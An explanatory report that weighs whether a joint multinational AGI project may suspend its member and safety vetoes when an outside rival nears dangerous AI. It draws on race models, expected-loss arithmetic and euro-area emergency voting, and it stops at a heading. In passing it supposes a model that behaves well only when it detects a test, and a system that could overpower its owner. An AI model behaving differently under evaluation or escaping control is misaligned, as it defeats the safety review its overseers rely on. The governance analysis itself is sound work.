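# Suspending vetoes in a joint AGI project when an outside rival nears dangerous AI

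## Joint AGI projects, vetoes and the breakout scenario

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of work that people do. A joint AGI project would build such a system under the shared ownership and oversight of several governments. Its advocates mostly want a lead over everybody else that is long enough for the builders to go slowly when they need to, and vetoes to prevent any single government from controlling the result or any unsafe system from going ahead. These aims can conflict in a breakout, when an outside state or company (a rival) gets close to a dangerous capability before the project can respond under its ordinary rules. The vetoes that make the project trustworthy may then make it too slow. This raises the question of whether a joint project should be able to suspend its vetoes, either to speed up or to act against the rival.

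Definitions of AGI vary. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same about the company's GPT-6 Astra model. Neither gave a definition or a test, which prompted the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The definition that best fits a joint project is the philosopher William MacAskill's, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, however expert they are. MacAskill grants that this is a much higher bar than some people have in mind. His draft treaty has an expert committee decide, if necessary, when a system has met the definition.

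No joint AGI project exists. Competing companies build the most advanced systems, and a global project would need a perhaps unprecedented level of coordination between states, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The governments that signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) reaffirmed a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available. OpenAI has backed a US-led body that would include China, but for standards and oversight rather than joint development, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) does propose joint development. It urges mid-sized economies to pool chips, researchers and data without the United States or China,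 which by its figures control about 75% and 15% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Three proposals

MacAskill's plan, "Intelsat for AGI", is the most specific of the proposals, though he presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. It is named after an organisation that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the overview that accompanies the plan, describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions and leaving the daily running to the United States.

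The plan has nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence with one another, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is not a founder, in the hope that this makes it easier for China to join later. Votes follow equity, with 52% for the United States, which is enough to carry ordinary decisions alone but not major ones. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. They include:

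- which company gets the contract to develop AGI
- limits on the values and loyalties that the developers train into the system
- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- whether an outside country is in good standing
- enforcement of the project's agreements, and amendments to the treaty

Two further checks apply to the data centres and the model weights. Half of the project's data centres stand on US soil and half on other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding member have access to kill switches. Forethought does not say whether one government could use a switch alone. MacAskill suspects that the United States might refuse the idea, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy its own. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide the parts among the founders,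 so that nobody could use them until two thirds agreed. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography, can do this by splitting a key into nine pieces so that any six rebuild it and five reveal nothing. Both checks are meant to stop the United States from seizing the whole project once AGI exists. They also mean that a vote to suspend the vetoes would not be enough by itself, because founders would still have to hand over their key pieces.

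*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an older and more drastic proposal. The consortium would run one highly secure facility, the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, make cloud companies enforce the ban, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed out. The facility's staff would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move on slowly once they had proved those safe. Without such proof, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

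The paper contains no voting rules, so it is unclear which members could block what. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside the politics of getting a moratorium and the laws needed to enforce it. If MAGIC worked as intended, any rival would be violating the moratorium. Miotti, a co-author of the paper, has since asked governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

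Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers AGI development under the direct control of the US government. Such a project is a useful comparison because it has a single owner, and so no members with vetoes, and its checks are nearly all about safety.

The main one is a civilian-led board of technical experts, to which Congress would give binding authority over technical safety. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe in a particular setting, at each checkpoint. The checkpoints come before and after the main phase of training, before the project uses a model internally, and before a model gets new permissions. At each one, the board would have to approve by a supermajority. Any technician who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could have a training run halted at once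 through a designated colleague, though longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The President could also order a halt.

A separate geopolitics division would track the progress of adversaries, China above all, and plan for crises. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it kept strictly apart from the teams that build AGI, because people who want to go faster have a reason to exaggerate how close the other side is. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, as a precedent. Several of its scientists later believed that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven it to take risks.

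### Two kinds of veto

A member veto lets one member government, or a blocking minority of them, stop a project decision for any reason. It exists mainly so that a dominant state's partners don't have to rely on its promises. A safety veto lets the expert body that does the safety review stop a step it judges unsafe, but the body must give safety reasons for doing so. This veto protects people outside the project as much as the members.

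A member veto and a safety reviewers' veto cannot replace each other. A model might pass every safety test yet take orders from only one government, in which case only the other governments would have a reason to object. Or all nine governments might want a model in service by spring while the reviewers find that it behaves well only when it detects a test. Member vetoes would not help then, because no member would want to use one.

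The proposals give very different weight to member vetoes and safety vetoes. Forethought's draft has elaborate member vetoes but no separate body for safety review. It does require development to follow a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties precautions to a model's capabilities. However, the member governments, which want the system, would adopt that policy by a two-thirds vote. Hausenloy and colleagues demand proof of safety but do not say who would judge it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal has the strongest safety veto, and it has no member veto because the project has a single owner.

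A member's veto can also work against safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for holding AI development back, has a technical body maintain limits on research. A council that initially consists of the United States and China oversees that body, and either country can veto the body's decisions. One government could therefore block a tightening of the limits. Suspending a veto can remove either a safeguard or an obstacle to one, depending on which veto is suspended and what it was blocking.

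### A three-month warning

Suppose that nine governments run a joint project with a review board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes. One founding member reports that a laboratory outside the project will be able to automate AI research within three months. The laboratory's AI systems would then do the work of AI researchers, and each generation could help build the next. Forethought's treaty already requires members who want to train their own large models to accept oversight, to verify that they are not giving those models a meaningful ability to automate AI research.

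The project is preparing its own system, but reviewing and deploying it normally takes six months. The reporting member asks the others to shorten the process. Two members object, and together they have enough votes to block the request. The review board also objects, because it cannot yet say that the system is safe. The other governments have the report but cannot check its sources.

Six months is an assumption, but a reasonable one. A proposal prepared for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, would require any AGI system to spend at least three months under observation before certification, which alone would use up the whole warning (Christoph, 2024, *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*). The blocking votes are also an assumption. In Forethought's draft, two founders out of nine could not block a decision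 by headcount, but they could by share of votes if one of them were the United States.

If the report is true and the vetoes hold, the project finishes its review three months after the rival laboratory has built dangerous AI, so its carefully reviewed system comes second to one that may have been built with no care at all. If the report is false and the vetoes are suspended, the project deploys an unreviewed system to beat a rival that was not close. That outcome is the same whether the reporting member lied or made an honest mistake, but a member that lied has also learned how to remove its partners' vetoes and can do it again.

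No member can be sure which of these situations they are in. Requiring certainty before any suspension would amount to never suspending vetoes, but if one member's word were enough, the others would have no real veto.

MacAskill thinks most of the gains from a joint AGI project come from a monopoly on AGI development, which gives the developers time, and from limits that make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A breakout threatens the monopoly, but suspending the member vetoes to protect it weakens the limits on the leading country just when there is the most to gain from taking over the project.

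### Existing provisions for a rival's breakout

Forethought's draft has no emergency clause. It relies on exclusion to deal with outsiders. A country that trains very large models without permission loses its good standing, and with it a share of the profits, access to the project's models and all AI-related trade. That might deter a government that is years away from AGI, but it seems a weak threat against one that expects to get there in three months. Withdrawing good standing is also a major decision, so a blocking minority could stop it.

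The draft is less clear about speeding up. Its list of major decisions does not include starting or accelerating a training run. Within the agreed scaling policy, the United States could perhaps use its own majority to speed up training and face vetoes only at deployment, though the draft leaves unclear whether using a model inside the project counts as deployment. Under the original Intelsat's deadlock rule, some important decisions needed fewer allied votes after 60 days without agreement, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The AGI draft has no similar rule, and adding one during a crisis would mean amending the treaty, which is itself a major decision subject to the same voting requirements.

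Hastings-Woodhouse asks the geopolitics division for detailed plans for five crises: a pause in the US project, a threat of war, a Chinese breakout, the theft of model weights and an internal coup. The plans should be about as detailed as the general plan for nuclear war that the United States kept from 1961 to 2003. For a pause, Hastings-Woodhouse lists specific steps, which are to tell China, show it verifiable evidence of the danger if possible, and start work towards a treaty. For a breakout, meaning compelling evidence that China has AGI or is about to get it, Hastings-Woodhouse says only that the division should prepare. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a project may tolerate some risk of catastrophe for fear that adversaries will overtake it. The checkpoints are partly a remedy for that, which suggests that the board should not relax them in a breakout, though the proposal never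 addresses the question directly.

Christoph comes closest to an emergency procedure. The IAIGO would be a treaty body under the United Nations that forbids unauthorised AGI development and coordinates its own research programme. Its Executive Council could use emergency powers when an AGI system behaves dangerously or when unauthorised development threatens global safety, which would cover the laboratory in the story. The chair and at least two deputy chairs could act together, and the full council would review their action within 48 hours. The same section allows emergency measures by two thirds of the *available* council members, with review within seven days, and Christoph does not explain how the two routes fit together. The two-thirds vote replaces a "usual consensus requirement", yet elsewhere the council decides by qualified majority to avoid vetoes. Christoph sorts crises into three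 levels and says that each has its own activation criteria, but does not list them. An existential risk counts as the most severe level, but Christoph does not say how much evidence of one the council would need.

The council's powers all stop or restrict something. It could order the shutdown of dangerous systems, limit access to computing power worldwide, impose emergency patches or controls, and coordinate an international response. The reporting member could ask the council to cut off the outside laboratory's computing power, but this would work only if the laboratory's host state or its chip suppliers cooperated. The member could not use these powers to shorten the project's own three months of observation, and none of the other proposals contains a rule for doing that either.

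## Whether a rival's approach is a reason to speed up

The member that brings the three-month warning wants the project to shorten its review. The request makes sense only if four things are true:

- The rival is close to a dangerous capability.
- It matters greatly who gets there first.
- Speeding up would change who gets there first.
- The extra accident risk is smaller than the loss that speeding up avoids.

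### Expected loss

A simple formula connects these claims. Let q be the chance that the project gets to the capability first, and a the chance that its own system then causes a catastrophe. Let r be the chance that the rival's system causes one if the rival gets there first, and v the loss if the rival wins without an accident. A catastrophe counts as 1 and a safe win for the project as 0. Then:

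Expected loss = q·a + (1 − q)·(r + (1 − r)·v)

The part before the plus sign covers a win for the project, and the rest covers a win for the rival, which ends in either a catastrophe or the smaller loss v.

Suppose that r = 0.2 and v = 0.3, so the expected loss from a rival's win is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The numbers in this example are illustrative. In an even race under the ordinary rules, the project's chance of winning, q, is 0.5 and its accident risk, a, is 0.05. Speeding up raises q to 0.8 and a to 0.20, so the expected loss barely rises, from 0.245 to 0.248. If the rival is actually far behind, speeding up raises q only from 0.8 to 0.95, while a still rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The expected loss then goes from 0.128 to 0.212.

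| Rival | Project's pace | q | a | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.245 |
| Close | Faster | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.248 |
| Far behind | Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.128 |
| Far behind | Faster | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.212 |

Rearranging the formula gives a loss of 0.44 − q × (0.44 − a). Speeding up therefore helps only if it increases the chance of winning multiplied by how much better a project win is than a rival win. In the even race, speeding up lowers the loss as long as the project's accident risk stays below about 0.196. Against the distant rival, the limit is about 0.11.

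Members will also disagree about v. With the other numbers unchanged, speeding up is the better choice in the even race once v is above about 0.31. A government that expects a rival's AI to subjugate it might put v at 0.7, and one on good terms with the rival's home state might put it at 0.1. They could agree on every technical fact and still honestly vote differently. Against the distant rival, speeding up would only be as good as not speeding up if v were 1, meaning that a safe win for the rival is as bad as a catastrophe.

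The members don't know whether the rival is close, so their decision also depends on how credible the warning is. When v = 0.5, speeding up cuts the loss from 0.325 to 0.280 if the rival is close but raises it from 0.160 to 0.220 if the rival is not, so the project should speed up only if it thinks the warning is more than about 57% likely to be true. When v = 0.3, the project should not speed up even if it is certain that the warning is true.

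The formula favors speeding up in one respect, because it assigns no loss to a safe win for the project. Suspending member vetoes could make it easier for one government to take over the project. If that risk adds an expected loss of 0.05 to each safe win, the loss from speeding up in the even race rises from 0.248 to 0.280.

### How close the rival is

Public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI varied widely in 2026. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3%. Seven weeks later, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported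 that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

These figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because one is a percentage on a performance ranking and the other is a number of months. Neither measures how long a laboratory needs to automate AI research. The AI company Anthropic argues that democracies have a commanding lead in hardware, and an analysis it cites puts the Chinese firm Huawei at only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. Anthropic attributes the strength of Chinese models partly to smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. It competes with the Chinese laboratories, so its account is not neutral, but a rival can clearly perform close to the leaders on tests while being far behind in chips.

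A rival may also be close because it is careless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier, so developers who ignore safety may get there first. If so, r is probably higher than average in the cases that set off an alarm, which strengthens the argument for speeding up. It also suggests that the project's own shortcuts would add risk.

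### How much it matters to be first

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives reasons to think v is large. If AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a big enough lead in technology and other things to dominate the world. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very rapidly, or disarm other powers without bloodshed. How likely this is depends on how fast and for how long AI improves itself, and on whether the project needs outside suppliers for this. Forethought calls all this speculative, and also considers a future in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

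Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage would require a gain in military capability that undermined nuclear deterrence and came extremely quickly, since a gradual gain would give other states time to keep up. They think this is most plausible for superintelligence. A state might instead benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first to build it would matter less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that the gains from racing may be smaller than people think. This evidence doesn't narrow v down very far, so a project that decided by majority would in effect be using the majority's guess.

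### Whether speed changes who arrives first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, a laboratory that puts half its computing power into making its models more capable gets through this period in 18 months. Halving that share lengthens the period only to 22.1 months, because the stock of chips keeps growing and a slower laboratory does the later work with more of them. Quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace.

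That is assumed, not measured, but it suggests how hard a late sprint would be. If the project's remaining six months were all research, it would need about four times the computing power to finish in three. If they are mostly review, more chips help less, and the obvious way to save three months is to check less, so nearly all the speedup would come from accepting more accident risk.

If the rival sees the sprint and speeds up equally, q goes back to 0.5 while the project's accident risk stays at 0.20, and the expected loss in the example becomes 0.320. If the rival also cuts corners, so that r goes from 0.2 to 0.3, the loss is 0.355. A behavioural study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), gives some support for this kind of reaction. Participants took account of their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely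 to choose the unsafe option. A simplified game is weak evidence about governments, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of states that compete over risky technologies, suggests that a laggard holds off using the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable.

The project's progress can also help the rival directly. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state that steals model weights can close much of its gap with the leader at little cost. If the project relaxed its security to move faster, it could therefore speed up the rival too.

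### Models of a race

The formula treats the project's accident risk as a given, but developers in a race choose how careful to be, partly in response to each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. The number e stands for enmity and plays much the same part as v in the expected-loss formula.

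Armstrong and colleagues solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would want to depart alone, under three assumptions about knowledge. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- about 42% if both teams know both capabilities

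They call this "the curse of too much information". When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that learns of a close competitor cuts its safety to stay in front. More information does not always raise the risk. With e and μ both at 0.5, the same formulas give a 67% risk when all capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own. Still, even an accurate warning of a breakout can do harm by persuading the project that it can't be careful and stay ahead.

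In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made winning a matter of probability. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races luck matters more, cutting corners helps little, and the benefit of learning that the other side is far away outweighs the danger of learning that it is near.

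The atomic bomb is one of their examples of a race that became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States drastically increased spending on building the weapon, and safety spending fell relative to that. If AI follows this pattern, the final months before a dangerous capability are the worst time for two well-matched sides to learn how close they are.

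A modest sprint may be worse than either a huge one or none. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled subsidies that give one developer cheaper computing power. A large enough subsidy can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the others can hardly compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small one can reduce safety. Favouring a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often reduces safety too. A three-month acceleration looks much more like the small subsidy, although the paper is about the price of chips, not skipped tests.

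Gan's model assumes that, at full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three of the 18 months, when the systems are most capable and improving fastest. If that split is even roughly right, a project that cuts review in those months loses it when it is most needed. Gan takes the overall 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also has no outside aggressor, and it assumes that an accident at any laboratory ruins all of them.

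### The lead and the trap

MacAskill wants a lead because it gives the developers time. To build one, governments in his Forethought plan would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would gladly trade that for the ability to stop and start. He also worries that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind competitors. In the formula, a long lead keeps *q* high while the project takes enough time to keep *a* low. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since the leader's safety grows with its lead.

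This is a good argument for building a lead early, but a weaker one for waiving review in a breakout, since the lead was meant to give the project time for its checkpoints. Waiving review might still work if the project sprinted through one fairly safe stage, regained its lead, and then paused before a more dangerous stage. The reviewers would have to know which stages were fairly safe, and the rival would have to not catch up again during the pause.

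Katzke and Futerman take the opposite side, and they do it by accepting the assumptions of people who want to race. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They then argue that racing would be extremely dangerous for anyone who believes this, for three reasons:

- It invites war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the system is ready. The leader could avoid this if its adversaries were unaware of the danger, but then it would have nobody to race. It could try to hide the project, but a project of that size is hard to hide. Or its adversaries might expect to win, but then they must be close behind, and the leader has no margin for caution.
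- It makes loss of control more likely and more harmful. An advantage over every other military would probably require extremely fast progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system. A system that could defeat a superpower could also defeat its owner.
- It concentrates power at home. The few people who controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country.

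Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

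A real breakout, however, is evidence that the rival is not holding back, and in a trust dilemma the best reply to a state that is certain to race is to race as well. The argument is therefore strongest before a breakout, as a reason not to start a race, and weaker once the rival is three months away. Even then, it still matters if the rival is racing only because it fears the project, which could well be the case when nine governments are building AGI together and have shut the rival out.

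Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found a trust dilemma in only one of the four situations in their model. In another, both states think losing control would be so terrible that each pauses whatever the other does. In a third, both fear the rival's victory more than a catastrophe, so both race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. In a fourth, a cautious leader pauses and a laggard sees a chance to overtake it. A breakout could fit either of the last two, so members would have to judge what the rival fears as well as how far along it is.

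### Responses other than speed

A mutual halt is the most direct alternative. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too, though Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model of two competing firms, each wants to stop if the other does, but learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, both may race until disaster strikes. If each thinks it too likely that the other would never stop, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a longer lead before the other responds.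 Both papers are about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

A project that wants talks has a reason to show the rival its progress. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, which finds that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities. But the teams in that paper's model cannot agree to stop, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. A project that intended to race would likewise be safer if neither side knew much. It would make sense for a project to decide to offer a halt first, then exchange information as part of that offer.

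Three months is a short time for such a deal. Anthropic says a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, according to Gan. In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone reduces risk, but by less than a common rule would.

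Other responses can protect the project's position without loosening its review:

- Better security stops the rival from closing the gap with the project's own weights and research. It costs some time and money, and Katzke and Futerman warn that it can't be perfect. They also think a project that nobody can spy on is more likely to provoke an attack.
- Tighter limits on chips slow the rival down instead of hurrying the project. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. This probably works over years, and would do little against a laboratory that already has its chips.
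- The project can offer the rival a share. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a leader gains by giving a laggard some technology if the laggard leaves the race, provided that the two are not too close. An offer therefore has better prospects before a breakout than during one. The project could also support a careful rival, as OpenAI has pledged to do in some circumstances.
- More resources for safety work can shorten the review without lowering its standard. Gan assumes diminishing returns here as well, so that four times the computing power for safety research makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. But the project could take that computing power from its paying customers, and members would have no veto to suspend.

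## Ways to suspend a veto

The project could take all of those steps without suspending any veto. To speed up over some members' objections, it would need a fast-track authority, a power written in advance to decide under looser rules than usual once somebody has recognized an emergency. If the same members both recognize the emergency and decide how to respond, the others have very little protection.

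### Five forms

The looser rules take five main forms, and each moves power to different people:

- A lower voting threshold means that fewer members have to agree. Large members gain, because they are already close to the threshold. Small members lose most, because nobody needs their votes any more.
- With a smaller deciding body, a committee acts for everyone. Members with a seat gain, and the rest can only complain afterwards. Christoph's proposal works like this when the chair and two deputies act alone until the full council reviews their decision.
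- Under a silence rule, a proposal passes unless somebody objects before a deadline. Every member formally keeps its veto. Power shifts to whoever writes the proposal and sets the deadline, and away from governments that have few experts or decide slowly.
- Delegation lets the project's director decide within set limits. This strengthens the director, and also whoever can dismiss the director.
- Under reversed voting, a measure stands unless a majority stops it. Whoever can start a measure gains, because the opponents now have to build the majority.

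In the story of the three-month warning, two of nine governments object to a shorter review. A lower threshold would let the other members outvote them. A silence rule would not help the reporting member, because either objector could stop the request with a single letter. Such a rule helps only when the other members are undecided or inattentive. Under reversed voting with equal votes, the two objectors would have to win over three more governments before the deadline, and an undecided government would in effect be supporting the faster schedule.

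### The arithmetic of the Intelsat draft

Votes are not equal in Forethought's draft. Besides the 52% of the equity for the United States, the eight other founders get 15% between them, countries in good standing get 10%, and non-founding members can buy the last 23% in stages. Companies can buy shares too, but only countries can vote. Forethought does not say whether equity without votes counts towards the total when the project works out two thirds for a major decision. The answer changes who has a veto:

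| Equity that counts towards the total | Total, in points | US share | Points the US needs from others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders and countries that buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All equity, with or without a vote | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |

The United States can carry a major decision on its own as long as the votes total no more than 78 points. It would probably start in that position, since nobody has bought any of the 23% at the start, and the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing have no vote. The American share of the vote would then fall only if other countries, rather than companies, bought the shares.

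Counting all equity has the opposite effect. If only founders can vote but the threshold is two thirds of all equity, or 66.7 of 100 points, the United States needs 14.7 of its partners' 15 points. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a major decision. The same sentence in the treaty can therefore give a country like New Zealand a full veto or no influence, depending on which equity is counted.

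The summary of the plan also requires the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States needs five partners however the points are counted, and any four founders can block a decision. The draft treaty text omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, including treaty amendments. Read literally, it might let the United States rewrite the treaty alone, without needing an emergency clause. The omission is probably a mistake, since the text is meant to spell out the summary, but it shows that the partners' veto depends almost entirely on the founder requirement.

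A fast-track clause for this project would therefore have to specify which condition it relaxes. If it drops the required number of founders but keeps the two-thirds vote requirement, the United States may be able to decide alone. If it drops the vote requirement but keeps the required number of founders, six partners could overrule the United States, which would be very unlikely to sign such a clause.

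### What counts as a major decision

Members can also get around a veto by describing a decision as one that needs no special majority. The draft's list of major decisions covers deployment, weight releases and enforcement. Anything not on the list is decided by a simple majority, which the United States has.

Some of what is left over matters a great deal in a breakout. Besides the pace of training, it seems to include:

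- Approval for a member's own large training run. Members may not train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a measure of the total calculation) unless the project approves. Giving approval isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could perhaps approve its own national run. It would still face the oversight that the treaty requires for such runs.
- The threshold itself, which the project may change over time.
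- Applying the scaling policy. Adopting the policy takes a supermajority, but the draft does not say who decides whether a particular model has reached a level that calls for more precautions.

The draft also doesn't say who decides whether a decision is major. The United Nations Security Council has had this problem since 1945. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones. The powers that sponsored the UN Charter declared that the veto also applies to the question of whether a matter is procedural, which is known as the double veto. A joint AGI project could similarly treat a doubtful decision as major unless two thirds of the votes and six founders are against doing so. However, a blocking minority could then hold up routine work by calling it major.

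### An emergency majority in the euro area

The European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which lends to euro countries in financial trouble, has a real rule for suspending vetoes. Under the ESM's *Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2021), a decision to lend normally needs the agreement of every member that takes part in the vote, though an abstention does not block it. The emergency rule works in four steps:

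1. The European Commission and the European Central Bank must both conclude that failing to decide urgently would threaten the economic and financial sustainability of the euro area.
2. The members then vote, with votes in proportion to the capital they have put in.
3. The loan passes with 85% of the votes cast.
4. The ESM moves money into an emergency reserve to cover the risk of a loan that some members may have opposed.

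The Commission and the central bank, which certify emergencies, can attend meetings as observers but cannot vote. Finance ministers therefore cannot declare an emergency to win a vote, and the two certifiers cannot lend anything themselves.

Under the 85% threshold, only the three largest members keep a veto. The capital shares that ESM (2026) published when Bulgaria joined give Germany 26.5%, France 19.9% and Italy 17.5%, so each can still block a loan alone, but Spain, with 11.6%, cannot. The 14 smallest of the 21 members hold less than 13% together, so they could not block a loan even if they all voted against it.

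Small states noticed this before the European Stability Mechanism (ESM) treaty took effect. Estonia would have about 0.19% of the votes and might have to pay up to €1.3 billion, roughly 8.5% of its annual output. Its Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws are constitutional, asked the Supreme Court to strike down the emergency vote. The court upheld it by ten votes to nine in July 2012, and six judges complained that the decision was rushed (Ginter 2013, *Constitutionality of the European Stability Mechanism in Estonia*). The government had argued that requiring unanimity had already caused problems in the ESM's predecessor. The finance minister also said it would be very embarrassing for Estonia, long a net recipient of European aid, to stay out.

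The drafters had first planned for unanimity alone, and they added the emergency vote as the debt crisis got worse, as Hofmeister (2018) recounts. They managed this because the treaty was still open. ESM's *Agreement Amending the Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026) shows how hard it is to do later. The agreement would let the ESM lend to the fund that winds up failing banks, as a rule within 12 hours of a request. It contains two ideas that a joint AGI project could borrow:

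- After two emergency votes on such loans, the procedure switches off until the governors agree unanimously to restore it. They must review the majority required when they do, and they may not lower it.
- The directors can delegate these loans to the managing director, but only unanimously, and only for a set period and amount. Each member thus gives up its veto once, knowing the limits.

The limit of two uses addresses the worry that a member that gets past the vetoes with a false alarm will do it again. However, none of this is in force. Italy was still the only member that had not ratified the agreement in November 2026, according to *Mes*, a report by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. One government has thus held up faster decisions for everyone, and a joint AGI project could expect the same if it waited for a breakout before writing its own clause.

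The 85% figure wouldn't transfer directly to an AGI project. If only founders voted in the Intelsat draft, 85% would be a higher bar than the ordinary two thirds, and the United States would need about a third of its partners' points. The certifiers would be harder to copy, because an AGI project would need two non-voting bodies that understood AI and could see the intelligence behind a warning.

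### The Iran snapback

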